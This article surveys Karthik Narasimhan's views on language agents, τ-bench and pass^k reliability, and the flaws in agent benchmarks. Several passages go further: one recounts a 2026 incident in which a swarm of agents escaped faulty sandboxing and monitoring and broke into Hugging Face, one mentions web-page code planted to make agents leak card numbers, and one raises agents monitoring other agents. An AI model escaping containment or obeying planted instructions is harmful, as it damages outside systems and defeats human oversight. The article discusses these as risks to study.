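# Karthik Narasimhan's views on agent capabilities, reliability and real-world deployment

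## Who Narasimhan is and what he says agents can do

Karthik Narasimhan is a computer scientist at Princeton University who works on language agents, which are programs that use a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to take actions as well as write text. An agent can look up an order, change a booking or fix a software bug. Narasimhan co-wrote several of the papers that started the field, and he led research at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents to businesses. He thinks agents can already do a good deal of useful work, but that they are held back because they behave inconsistently, follow rules badly and face tests that look little like the jobs companies want to give them.

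### Career and interests

Narasimhan finished his doctorate at MIT in 2017 and then spent a year as a visiting researcher at OpenAI, according to the *Speaker bios* for a 2024 workshop at Princeton. Four pieces of joint work matter most here:

- GPT (2018) showed that a model that learns to predict the next word can take on many different language tasks.
- ReAct (2022) is a method in which a model alternates written reasoning with actions and reads the result of each action before the next step.
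- SWE-bench (2023) tests whether an AI system can resolve real issues from software projects.
- SWE-agent (2024) is an agent that takes the description of such an issue and tries action after action, sometimes hundreds, until it has a fix.

Narasimhan has almost certainly left his post as head of research at Sierra, though he still writes papers with the company's staff and with its support. Sierra's author page, *Karthik Narasimhan*, and his own homepage both give him that title. But the homepage is probably out of date, because it also says he is on sabbatical, while Princeton CDH's *Check Out Our Curated Fall 2026 Course List!* (2026) includes a graduate course on AI agents under his name. In a first-person biography for the data company Snorkel, Snorkel AI's *Karthik Narasimhan*, he dates the Sierra post to 2023–25. The most recent evidence, *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and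 colleagues, 2026), a September 2026 paper on voice agents, lists him under Princeton alone and four of his co-authors under Sierra.

His commercial ties align with his views. Sierra was valued at $15 billion in May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI agent startup Sierra valued at $15B in new $950M funding round* (2026). Ray and colleagues declare that the Sierra and Mercor authors are employees and that the authors have no other relevant interests. Read literally, this means Narasimhan has no stake in either company. Snorkel AI, which sells expert data and benchmarks to AI developers, counts him among its "technical advisors and distinguished affiliates". Both Sierra and Snorkel gain when customers conclude that an off-the-shelf model is not dependable enough. That conclusion may still be right, but the companies' interest in it is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't stand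 to profit.

### What a language agent does

Sierra's *τ-Bench*, a June 2024 blog post, introduces τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench"), the company's test of customer-service agents, with the example of an airline passenger who wants to change the destination of a flight. The agent asks for the booking number and looks up the booking with a tool call, a structured request that runs a piece of the airline's software. It then checks the domain policy, the airline's written rules on which tickets a passenger may change and on what terms. If the rules permit the change, the agent searches for flights with a second tool call, lets the passenger choose, and rebooks with a third.

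Suppose an airline forbids any change to its cheapest fares. The booking software might still accept the change, and the passenger might plead for an exception. An agent could then get every tool call right and still break the airline's rules. In *τ-bench* (2024), Yao, Shinn and colleagues, including Narasimhan, describe this kind of rule-following as vital for real deployment and complain that earlier tests left it out.

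### The 2023 essay: why software suits agents

Narasimhan set out his expectations most fully in *Language Agents in the Digital World* (Yao and Narasimhan, 2023), a July 2023 essay with Shunyu Yao, his co-author on ReAct. The essay starts from a difficulty in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Its best-known successes, such as AlphaGo, came in games. A computer can play millions of games cheaply, but a game is a closed world, and skill at it transfers poorly to anything else. Robots work in the open world, where every attempt is slow and expensive.

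Websites and software avoid both problems, they argue, because people already do these tasks and a computer can run them at scale. Their example is WebShop, a simulated store with millions of products in which an agent reads pages, types searches and clicks buttons to find, say, a winter coat of a given size and colour for under $70. A second and perhaps more important advantage is that a language model already has a lot of knowledge from its training text, whereas an agent in a game or a robot usually starts from nothing. A developer can therefore describe the shopping task to the model and get a usable attempt. As companies open more of their software to such programs, the range of tasks grows, and Yao and Narasimhan expected agents to become more general as a result.

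### The ladder of automation

They arrange the jobs that agents might take over on a ladder with three steps.

The bottom step is tedious digital labour: filling in forms, repetitive spreadsheet work, customer support and fixing bugs. Apart from coding, most of this work takes a person only a couple of hours to learn, and it is dull enough that people make mistakes. Yao and Narasimhan saw "no fundamental barrier" to automating these jobs, since GPT-4 could already do many simple ones reasonably well when given a couple of examples. But they warned that human-level reliability and safety were still hard to reach, and that large-scale automation depended on both. Much of Narasimhan's later work addresses these two problems.

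The middle step covers jobs that combine software with people, such as selling, managing a project or acting as a personal assistant. An agent in these jobs must also infer what people leave unsaid, keep track of their preferences and earn their trust over time. The top step covers creative and intellectual jobs, in which the agent has no well-defined task. It has to choose its own goals and work for long stretches without any signal of success. Their examples include proposing research ideas and discovering mathematics with Coq, a program that checks proofs. They add that research on the higher steps need not wait for the lower ones, but that industrial deployment will probably go from easy to hard.

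The forecast about coding has held up well. In 2023 Yao and Narasimhan wrote that an agent able to write, run and debug code by itself was "on the horizon". The best-known coding product at the time, GitHub Copilot, only suggested code, though they cite a study of 95 people in which it cut average coding time by more than half. Within a year SWE-agent, from Narasimhan's laboratory, was writing, running and debugging code by itself. By 2026 coding agents are in common use. Ray and colleagues, for example, acknowledge using OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code to help with the code for their benchmark, analysis and figures.

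Mathematics has overtaken the essay. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries one of the million-dollar Millennium Prizes. A controversy followed, which The Batch's *Who's Responsible for Irresponsible AI?* (2026), an issue of an AI newsletter, made one of its headline topics, but it doesn't alter the point about capability. Work from the top of the ladder has arrived while work from the bottom two steps is still shaky. In the simulated customer-service calls that Ray and colleagues ran in six languages, the best of five voice systems completed 75.1% of tasks on average. (Text systems did considerably better than voice systems, so this is customer service in one of its harder forms.)

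A likely reason for this order is that the two kinds of work differ in how much failure they allow. Any number of attempts at a proof can fail as long as one succeeds and a checker can recognise it. A customer who phones about a refund gets one agent and one attempt, with no checker to discard a bad result. The ladder ranks jobs by how vague the task is and how rarely feedback comes, and doesn't account for this difference.

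Businesses also haven't waited for human-level reliability before buying agents. SiliconANGLE reported in May 2026 that, according to Sierra, nearly half of the Fortune 50 had adopted its software and its annual recurring revenue was $150 million. These figures measure sales, not how much of the work the agents finish without a person stepping in.

### Four risks and their remedies

In their essay, Yao and Narasimhan list robustness first among the risks. A chatbot's mistake produces a bad sentence, while an agent's may quickly delete files or move money before anybody notices. The safeguards of 2023 were crude. OpenAI, for instance, restricted ChatGPT's plugins to web requests that fetch information. They propose three improvements: human supervisors who watch and guide agents during a gradual rollout, mathematical guarantees that bound the worst an agent can do, and written principles for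 the agent to follow, modeled on Anthropic's Constitutional AI.

They propose regulating malicious use through licences for the largest models, strict rules on access to data, and criminal penalties. They are concerned about people who use agents for phishing or to attack websites, and about attackers who plant code in a web page so that someone else's well-behaved agent leaks credit card numbers.

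In 2026, a swarm of agents that an OpenAI team had deployed broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident bore out the worry and blurred the line between these two risks, because it looked like malicious use but resulted from a failure of containment. Penalties for hackers would have done little to prevent it. The opening letter in The Batch accepts press reports that 1,200 agents carried out the attack, but it blames faulty monitoring and faulty sandboxing (the barriers meant to keep a program away from outside systems) and treats both as bugs to fix. Yao and Narasimhan had warned in their 2023 essay that such barriers would become harder to maintain as agents grew more autonomous, and that warning is probably more convincing now than it was then.

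They are fairly relaxed about jobs. They expect some to disappear and others to change, much as coachmen became drivers, and think a person may end up overseeing a team of agents. They propose education and retraining as the remedy. Three years later, the question is still open. Arvind Narayanan, also at Princeton, expects jobs to change radically but denies that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. His argument, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), is about how technology spreads, and it is compatible with most of the essay's predictions.

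The last risk is existential, because agents with human-level ability in many fields and control over things in the world could endanger humanity. Yao and Narasimhan call this the least understood of the four risks and propose research into how the models work internally and into oversight methods that can keep pace with them. One suggestion is to have language agents monitor other language agents. This is the least developed part of the essay, which does not explain why a monitor would be more trustworthy than the agent it watches, or what to do if the research comes too late.

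### Brussels, 2024

A year later, at the Open AGI Summit in Brussels in July 2024, Narasimhan sounded more cautious. Unsigned notes, *Karthik Narasimhan* (2024), give the main points of his talk, though the wording may be the note-taker's. He defined a language agent as anything that can understand and generate language and also take action, which includes humans. He said that writing code is only about 20% of software engineering and that most of the effort goes into debugging, refactoring and maintenance, so an agent like SWE-agent has more to offer than a program that only completes lines of code. He also expected that agents would soon talk to one another as well as to people.

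He then named three challenges. Developers need good evaluations, because a fixed set of questions is unlikely to predict how an agent will behave in a setting that changes as it acts. They need principled frameworks for building agents, and he gave CoALA, which he had helped write, as an example. They also have to make agents trustworthy and safe, since a system that acts repeatedly can do far more than a model that answers once.

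Citing τ-bench, he told the audience that current agents were not good enough for the job, and that even the best models' performance fell quickly when they had to succeed at the same scenario several times. The 2023 essay had already distinguished reasonable performance from reliability, but there unreliability only qualified a hopeful forecast. By 2024, when he had a benchmark and a product to sell, it had become his main subject.

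### The 2026 course and the rest of the record

The same three challenges appear in nearly the same words in Princeton NLP's *L14* (2026), the slides for a spring 2026 lecture on language agents. The slides are best read as course material rather than as Narasimhan's current opinion, because they don't identify the lecturer. Narasimhan taught the course jointly with Tri Dao, according to Princeton CDH's *Check Out Our Curated Spring '26 Course List* (2025), but someone else may have given this lecture, as Wettig did with the April 2025 agents lecture, *LLM Agents* (2025).

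The slides are more concrete than the Brussels notes about the benefits of agents. In tests with Google's PaLM model, ReAct raised success on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, from 45% with actions alone to 71%. On WebShop, success rose from 30.1% to 40%, so the agent still failed three shopping tasks in five. The slides are also more concrete about harm. An agent automates a whole chain of decisions, so one early mistake can spoil everything after it, and the examples given are deleted emails and emptied bank accounts. For the wider dangers, the slides cite the 2023 essay, repeat its four risks and add the question of how to align agents with human values. Some of this material may have been carried over out of habit, since the examples of deployed agents are AutoGPT and Adept, both familiar from 2023.

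Little else is available in Narasimhan's own words. In August 2024 he joined a panel on evaluating agents for real-world use at an online workshop hosted by Princeton Language and Intelligence (2024), but the organisers posted only a video, with no text of his remarks. The Sierra post that introduced τ-bench counts as partly his because VentureBeat's *Sierra's new benchmark reveals how well AI agents perform at real work* and SiliconANGLE (2024) both quote it as his writing, including the line that companies must test an agent "in as realistic a scenario as possible" before they deploy it. There seems to be no long interview and no essay on agents that he wrote alone. Nearly everything else is a paper with several authors. Barres, a co-author on the voice-agent paper, describes leading the current work on τ-bench, the benchmark most closely tied to Narasimhan's name. Narasimhan's own views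 on the agents of late 2026 must largely be inferred from co-authored papers.

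## Why he says an average score does not show reliability

A company with millions of customers gets the same request again and again, in different words, and needs its agent to handle it correctly and within the company's rules every time. Narasimhan argues that an average score doesn't show whether the agent will do so. Yao and colleagues built τ-bench to address this problem. They argued that an agent fit for deployment must follow the business's rules, gather information over a long conversation, and stay consistent over millions of interactions. Most benchmarks at the time gave the agent everything it needed in one instruction, then reported the share of tasks it completed.

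Suppose two passengers with identical tickets ask for the same refund, and the agent approves one and refuses the other. The airline has broken its own policy in one of the two cases. A company can also be held liable for such errors. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, recount how Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy ruled out. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that defence and ordered the airline to pay damages.

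Yao and colleagues left out methods in which an agent fails, reflects and tries again, because a live customer gives an agent only one attempt.

### How τ-bench works

Every τ-bench task has a database, such as a shop's customers and orders, which neither the agent nor the customer can see directly. The agent has tools to read and change it, and a policy document to follow. A second language model, GPT-4, plays the customer from written instructions that the agent never sees. The retail version has 500 customers, 50 products, 1,000 orders and 115 tasks. The airline version has 500 customers, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and 50 tasks.

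The software enforces some of the rules, for instance by refusing a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. Others depend on the agent alone, such as the airline's free baggage allowance, which varies with membership tier and cabin.

When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct final state. It also checks that the agent's messages contain any facts the customer needed, such as the size of a refund. The agent scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise. This only works if each task has a single correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues ran trial conversations and rewrote the customer's instructions until they could find no ambiguity. The method is quick and needs no human judge, but it can pass an agent that broke the policy, for example by making the right change without first asking the customer to confirm it.

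### One task from start to finish

In one retail task, a simulated customer named Yusuf Rossi wants to exchange two items from an order he has received for a keyboard with clicky switches and a thermostat that works with Google Home. Under his instructions, he will accept a keyboard without a backlight if nothing closer is available, and he wants everything dealt with in one go. The policy allows one exchange per order and requires the agent to collect all the items in a list before calling the exchange tool. The correct final database therefore shows one exchange covering both items.

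The agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, began well. Rossi declined to give an email address, so it identified him by name and postcode, as the policy permits. It found no exact match for the keyboard and offered two near ones. Rossi chose the one without a backlight, and the agent submitted an exchange for the keyboard alone. This changed the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested". The agent then found the right thermostat, got Rossi's confirmation and called the exchange tool again. The tool returned an error because only delivered orders qualify. The agent passed the case to a human and wrongly wrote in its note that the order was still marked as delivered.

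The agent scored zero, although nearly every step was sensible. Rossi had mentioned "a couple of exchanges" in his first message, so the agent had reason to ask about the other item before acting. In another run the simulated customer might name both items at once, and the same agent would have a much better chance of succeeding.

### Measuring consistency

τ-bench repeats each task to see how much such accidents matter. The wording of the conversation changes from run to run, while the request, the starting database and the correct outcome stay the same. Yao and colleagues proposed a measure called pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all of k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. An older measure, pass@k, comes from tests of code generation and gives the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the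 estimates are:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. C(c, k) / C(n, k) is the share of those choices that contain only successes, and C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) is the share that contain only failures.

If an agent succeeds in three of four attempts at a task and k is 2, three of the six possible pairs of attempts contain only successes, so pass^2 is 0.5. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 1. This record is perfect for a programmer who can test two versions and keep the one that works, but mediocre for a company whose next two customers both need an answer.

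The spread of successes across tasks matters as much as the average. If an agent always completes six tasks in ten and never completes the other four, its average and its pass^8 are both 60%. An agent that completes each task 60% of the time has the same average, but its pass^8 is 0.6^8, or about 1.7%.

GPT-4o averaged 61.2% in retail, and its pass^8 was just under 25%. With the same average, its pass^8 would have been about 2% if its success rate had been the same on every task, and 61% if it had always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the rest. An agent that always completed 24% of the tasks, and completed each of the others 49% of the time, would produce almost exactly GPT-4o's two figures.

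Over a million calls spread evenly across the tasks, the two imaginary 60% agents would each fail about 400,000 people, but the company can do more about the failures of the consistent one. Those always fall on the same four kinds of request, so the company can send these to its staff and leave the agent the work it does perfectly. The other agent can fail on any request, so none is safe to leave to it. Sierra's launch post explains GPT-4o's result as a 25% chance of resolving "8 cases of the same issue with different customers". That is correct for an issue picked at random, but the chance was probably close to 100% for some issues and close to zero for many others.

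### The 2024 results

Yao and colleagues tested 12 models. GPT-4o scored highest, with 61.2% in retail and 35.2% in airline. Claude 3 Opus nearly matched it in airline, at 34.7%, but scored 44.2% in retail. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 20.0% in retail and 10.8% in airline.

To find out what went wrong, they read 115 of GPT-4o's retail conversations, one for each task. Forty had failed, four of them because of mistakes in the customer's instructions. The other 36 were the agent's fault:

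- About 55% involved a wrong detail in a tool call, or wrong or missing information for the customer. One customer wanted a dimmer desk lamp, preferably with an AC adapter, and the agent didn't find the one lamp that fitted.
- About 25% were wrong decisions, like the separate keyboard exchange, in which the agent misunderstood or overlooked a rule.
- About 19% were partly completed requests. One customer wanted wrong addresses fixed on every order, and the agent stopped after checking one.

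Rule-breaking thus caused a minority of the failures, at least in retail, where the rules are simple. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the agent's instructions and ran the tasks again, GPT-4o's retail score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. This suggests that the retail tasks hardly tested rule-following and that most of GPT-4o's successes came from common sense. In airline, where the rules are more arbitrary, its score fell from 33.2% (two points below the main result) to 10.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost barely a point in airline, probably because it could make little use of the rules anyway. A shop with unusual rules would therefore have learned little from a good retail score.

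### Present models

Average scores have since risen a great deal. Within a year of the launch, Sierra reported that the best models were passing 80% in retail. It also called the pass^k curves "far from ideal", though its only evidence was the 2024 paper. The best of 13 agents on Princeton's *Benchmark* page completed 58.8% of the 50 original airline tasks, 24 of which have known faults. On the other 26, the top score in Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* is 83.1%.

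Consistency on this kind of task has improved too. *GRADUS* (2026) reports results for τ²-bench, Sierra's later version, which adds telecom support to retail and airline. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88% of airline attempts and 89% of retail ones. Across all three domains, it averaged 90% with a pass^3 of 82%, and GPT-5.2 averaged 86% with a pass^3 of 76%. GPT-4o averaged 48% across the two original domains in 2024, and its pass^3 can't have been higher than its average. The tasks aren't identical, but the differences between them can't explain such a large improvement. However, these models date from late 2025, and succeeding three times in a row is easier than succeeding eight times. Nobody seems to have published pass^8 for a 2026 model on the customer-service tasks.

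On harder work the gap between average and repeated success is still wide, even for the newest models. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports eight runs of each of its audit tasks:

| Model | pass^1 | pass^3 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

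The models in the bottom two rows resemble the imaginary pair of agents. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have almost the same average, but Gemini completed 18% of the tasks on all eight runs, while Kimi did so for almost none. Anyone choosing between them on the average alone would miss this difference. The top two models are three points apart on average but 13 points apart on pass^8.

Agents are unreliable largely because they don't always do what they are able to do. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested 12 models on aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, with three runs of each task. When a model left out a required step in a failed run, it had often carried out that step in another run of the same task. This was true of more than half the omissions for 10 of the 12 models.

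Some failures, though, are consistent. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero on one group of tasks, and the best reached only 0.111. The average scores there are just as bad, so they don't make the agents look more reliable than they are. The agents can't do the work, so behaving more consistently wouldn't help.

### A wider test by other researchers

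Rabanser and colleagues, whose study first appeared in February 2026, put the claim to a broader test. They work at Princeton, as Narasimhan does, but list no connection with Sierra. They took their definition of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided it into four parts with 12 metrics between them:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task.
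- Robustness is whether performance holds up when tools fail, data formats change or a user rephrases the request.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks its constraints, and how much harm follows.

The revised version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models worked on the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing and file handling. The protocol called for five runs of each task. Further runs used paraphrased instructions, altered data formats, or tools that had a 20% chance of failing. The researchers turned off random word sampling where they could, so the results may make the agents look better than they are.

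Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Recent models broke fewer rules, handled broken tools well and estimated their overall success rate more accurately. But they still gave different results on repeated runs, and some did worse when only the wording of a request changed. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can do a task in more ways and so vary more.

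This supports Narasimhan, but less strongly than it seems, because the consistency metric is designed to exclude accuracy. For a task with success rate p, the metric is (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, the team's summary of the paper's first version, gave a range of 30% to 75% for this metric. Readers later found a mistake in the calculation, and the corrected scores are higher.

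Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the team posts its results, gives similar consistency scores to two models with very different success rates. Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, completed 20.5% of airline attempts and scored 0.761 for consistency, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, completed 79.5% and scored 0.829, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. These figures fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks. On that assumption, Haiku got mixed results on seven tasks and GPT-5.5 on five, but Haiku succeeded every time on at most three tasks and GPT-5.5 on at least 18. GPT-5.5 therefore did far better on pass^3, the kind of measure Narasimhan prefers, which counts only success in all three runs.

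### Does reliability simply come with capability?

A separate measure of reliability adds less information as an agent's average score approaches 100%, since a model that never fails is perfectly consistent. For any given average, pass^k is lowest when every task has the same success rate, so an agent that averages 99% must have a pass^8 of at least 92%. But an agent that averages 90% could have a pass^8 anywhere from 43% to 90%.

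Rabanser and colleagues reply that the objection holds only when accuracy is near perfect, and that researchers keep moving to harder tests as models solve the old ones. That seems right for now. At around 90% on τ²-bench, a buyer can learn a good deal about consistency from the average, but not everything. For example, a model that *GRADUS* trained by reinforcement learning scored within a point of Opus 4.5 on average but four points below it on pass^3. At the 30% to 70% typical of the audit tasks, a buyer can learn very little about consistency from the average.

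### When pass^k is too strict

To reach a pass^8 of 90%, an agent with the same success rate on every task would have to succeed 98.7% of the time. Not every job needs that much reliability. If each error does little harm and somebody can reverse it later, the total harm depends on how many errors there are, so the average is the right figure to watch. pass^k also treats all failures alike. Rossi got his new keyboard and a human to handle the thermostat, but the agent scored zero, just as it would have for refunding the wrong order.

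Rabanser and colleagues accept that the standard for reliability should depend on who acts on the result. A programmer who reviews each suggestion from a coding assistant catches many of its mistakes, which helps explain why such assistants spread before they were reliable. They argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but is unacceptable working alone. Narasimhan's strict measure suits the jobs he cares about, where the agent itself issues refunds or changes bookings.

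Passing difficult cases to a person would relax the standard there as well, but only if the agent can tell which cases are difficult. On the airline tasks, most models' stated confidence separated successes from failures no better than chance. GPT-5.5 did better. When one of its successes was compared with one of its failures, both chosen at random, it was more confident about the success 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A company that used that confidence to decide when to call in a person would still let many failures through to customers.

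## What he asks of a test, and whether his own tests meet it

Narasimhan and his co-authors want a test to resemble the job. The agent should talk with a customer, learn what that customer wants over several turns, follow written rules, and face the same task several times. A program should then score the result so that the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

Princeton NLP's slides for the spring 2026 lecture list five requirements without explanation: that a test be realistic, reproducible, measurable, scalable and easy to use. It is hard to meet all five at once. Real customers are often vague, and a vague request can have several acceptable outcomes, but an automatic check needs a single correct one. Tests with real people would be more realistic, but they are expensive and nobody can repeat them exactly.

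τ-bench gives up some realism on both counts, since each task has one right answer and a language model plays the customer. Narasimhan's later work tries to win some of it back. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, a paper he co-wrote, extend the benchmark to a bank whose rules lie scattered across 698 documents. They script only the turning points of a conversation. In one case the customer mentions that a lost card has turned up in a jacket pocket, but only after the agent has frozen all three cards. The language model improvises the rest.

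### The right result by the wrong route

Yao and colleagues concede that τ-bench can pass an agent that skips a required confirmation. Skipping it does no harm when the agent has understood the customer correctly, but the confirmation is meant to catch misunderstandings.

An agent can sometimes pass by doing nothing, because when a customer asks for something the policy forbids, the correct final database is the same as the initial one. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites an audit of ten agent benchmarks in which do-nothing agents passed 38% of airline booking tasks. GPT-4o passed a slightly smaller share in 2024.

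*MANTRA* (2026), a method for generating agent tests, checks the agent's procedure, including which tools it called and in what order. Six models attempted 285 tasks five times each, and none reached a very high level of compliance. All six did worse on the domains borrowed from τ-bench than on the others. About three quarters of the failed checks involved a missing tool call, and weaker models tended to change a record before looking anything up. An agent that makes these mistakes may still get the record right, and τ-bench would then pass it.

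The database check catches the errors that matter most to a business, such as a wrong refund. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) separated steps that change something, such as cancelling a booking or issuing a refund, from steps that only look something up. For three models on τ-bench, each additional deviation in a step that changes something cut the odds of success by 55% to 92% on airline tasks and 87% to 96% on retail tasks. This result is partly true by definition, since τ-bench measures success by those changes.

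Customers judge success differently. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks and then say how it went. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench failed successful, and 33% of those it passed unsuccessful or only partly successful, so they were about as likely to report success after a fail as after a pass. But a customer can't see the database, and may be pleased with a refund that the rules forbid or annoyed by a correct refusal. Some of the answer keys were also wrong. The result shows that τ-bench doesn't measure customer satisfaction, which a company would also want to know, but it doesn't show that the check misjudges whether the agent followed the rules.

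### Faulty tasks

Yao and colleagues checked their tasks with trial conversations but missed many faults. Cuadron and colleagues reported flawed and ambiguous tasks in 2025. Princeton's reliability team set aside nearly half of the airline tasks, and Princeton lists the kinds of fault that led it to do so. Some answer keys contain wrong passenger details, and others require the agent to cancel a flight that the policy forbids it to cancel. Some tasks refer to past dates, which makes the request impossible.

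Sierra included corrections from outside researchers in τ³-bench, the version it released in March 2026. *tau3 bench*, a documentation page for the testing tool EvalScope, reports more than 75 fixes across the airline, retail and banking domains. The banking tasks come from *τ-Knowledge*, where two reviewers who hadn't written the tasks checked every one but apparently still missed some errors.

In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) adapted the benchmark for Japanese and found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were still invalid. In one, the customer wants a flight of three hours or less, but the answer key includes one that takes seven and a half hours. In three retail tasks, the agent has to refuse an exchange for an identical item, although the policy doesn't require this.

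Such faults matter more as agents improve. Yano and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol three times on the English versions of 41 airline tasks that needed no changes and six that needed repair. It succeeded in 95.1% of attempts at the sound tasks and 27.8% of attempts at the faulty ones, so 13 of its 19 failures were on the six faulty tasks.

Faulty tasks can also make an agent look inconsistent. In some, the customer has several payment cards and no instruction about which to use, but the answer key accepts only one. An agent that picks at random between two cards will pass half the time, so its pass^8 on that task will be about 0.4%, although it has done nothing wrong. Some of the unreliability that Narasimhan points to may therefore come from the tasks, but not all of it, because agents also get mixed results on the 26 airline tasks that the Princeton team considers sound.

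Other agent benchmarks have similar problems. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairs raised scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking of 19 agents. So a buyer can still use a faulty benchmark to compare agents, but not to decide whether the best one is good enough.

A benchmark can also test too little of the policy. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, IBM, August 2026) used two language models to grade the 50 airline tasks in τ³-bench. The tasks scored low for consistency, between 3.5 and 5.3 out of 10, roughly the same as tasks written by small, weak models. These scores are partly unfair, because the graders took off marks for missing steps and most of τ³-bench's answers give only the final outcome.

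The figures on coverage are harder to dismiss. Koren and colleagues counted a rule as covered if customers asked for something the rule forbids in at least three tasks, and only 31% to 46% of the rules met that standard. An agent could misapply many of the airline's rules with little effect on its score, which is a weakness in a benchmark meant to test rule-following.

### Simulated customers

To check their simulated customers, Shi and colleagues sampled two conversations for each of their 97 tasks. Two people with expertise in customer service read all 194 and found four (2%) in which the customer made an error, such as inventing identity details, that could stop even a perfect agent from succeeding. That rate is low, but it only shows that the simulated customer follows its script. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their customers are simplified and don't vary in expertise, use colloquial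 or local language, or write ungrammatical or ambiguous messages.

The rate may also be specific to English. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in a study by Yano and colleagues, failed 63 of 342 runs on the Japanese retail tasks. A language model that reviewed the failures attributed 36 of them to the simulated customer.

Real people behave quite differently from simulated ones. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 29% of people's messages were short and 15% were polite. For customers simulated by GPT-4o, the figures were 1% and 49%. Simulated customers also gave more details at once. When the conversation went badly, they tended to suggest another approach, where a person would complain. The same agent, running on GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for agents.

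Some of that gap may instead come from mistakes by the participants. They were crowd workers acting out a stranger's request, and one who misread the instructions could make the agent fail. The agent did worse with four specialised simulators than with people, and Zhou and colleagues give a similar explanation, that these models were bad at playing the role.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. Simulation overstated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. It was least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so it would be least useful to a company with many such customers. Success rates also varied by up to nine points depending on which model simulated the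 customer.

That choice can matter far more. In *τ-Emotion-Bench*, Singh, Saeidi and colleagues (2026) gave simulated customers emotions such as anxiety, frustration and relief, and let them end the conversation when they were dissatisfied. GLM-5.3 had a pass^3 of 66.5% when GLM-5.2, a closely related model, played the customer, and 31.7% when Qwen3-235B did. A pass^3 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model played the customer, though these figures don't isolate the effect of emotion.

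When Zhou and colleagues instructed one customer simulator to behave more like the people in their study, its overall resemblance to them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people. Narasimhan co-wrote earlier work with a similar check, in which agents trained in WebShop, the simulated store, shopped on Amazon and eBay. Princeton NLP called the results promising in its slides.

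### Runs missing from the average

Yano and colleagues also found a fault in how τ-bench calculates its averages. When an agent returns an empty message or a badly formatted tool call, τ-bench treats this as a technical problem, like a lost connection, and retries up to three times. If the problem persists, it leaves the run out of the average.

Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, attempted 50 airline tasks three times each, and 75 of the 150 runs ended with an empty message. It still scored 93.3%, the highest of the 11 models compared. That score matches 70 successes in the other 75 runs, but 70 successes in all 150 would be only 46.7%. When Yano and colleagues counted such errors as failures, the model scored even lower, at 28.7%, probably because it could no longer retry. Strong models rarely make these errors, so their scores barely change. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.3% under the old method and 87.3%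 under the new one.

The old method is hard to defend, because an empty reply doesn't help a customer. It would especially mislead anyone choosing a small, cheap model. According to Yano and colleagues, Ray and colleagues' multilingual voice benchmark, which Narasimhan co-wrote, may have the same fault. But it isn't always clear whether the model or the benchmark caused a failure. On the Japanese tasks, Kimi K3 lost marks for sending customers text in a computer format, and a line in the benchmark's instructions seems to have caused this.

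### Cost, shortcuts and common standards

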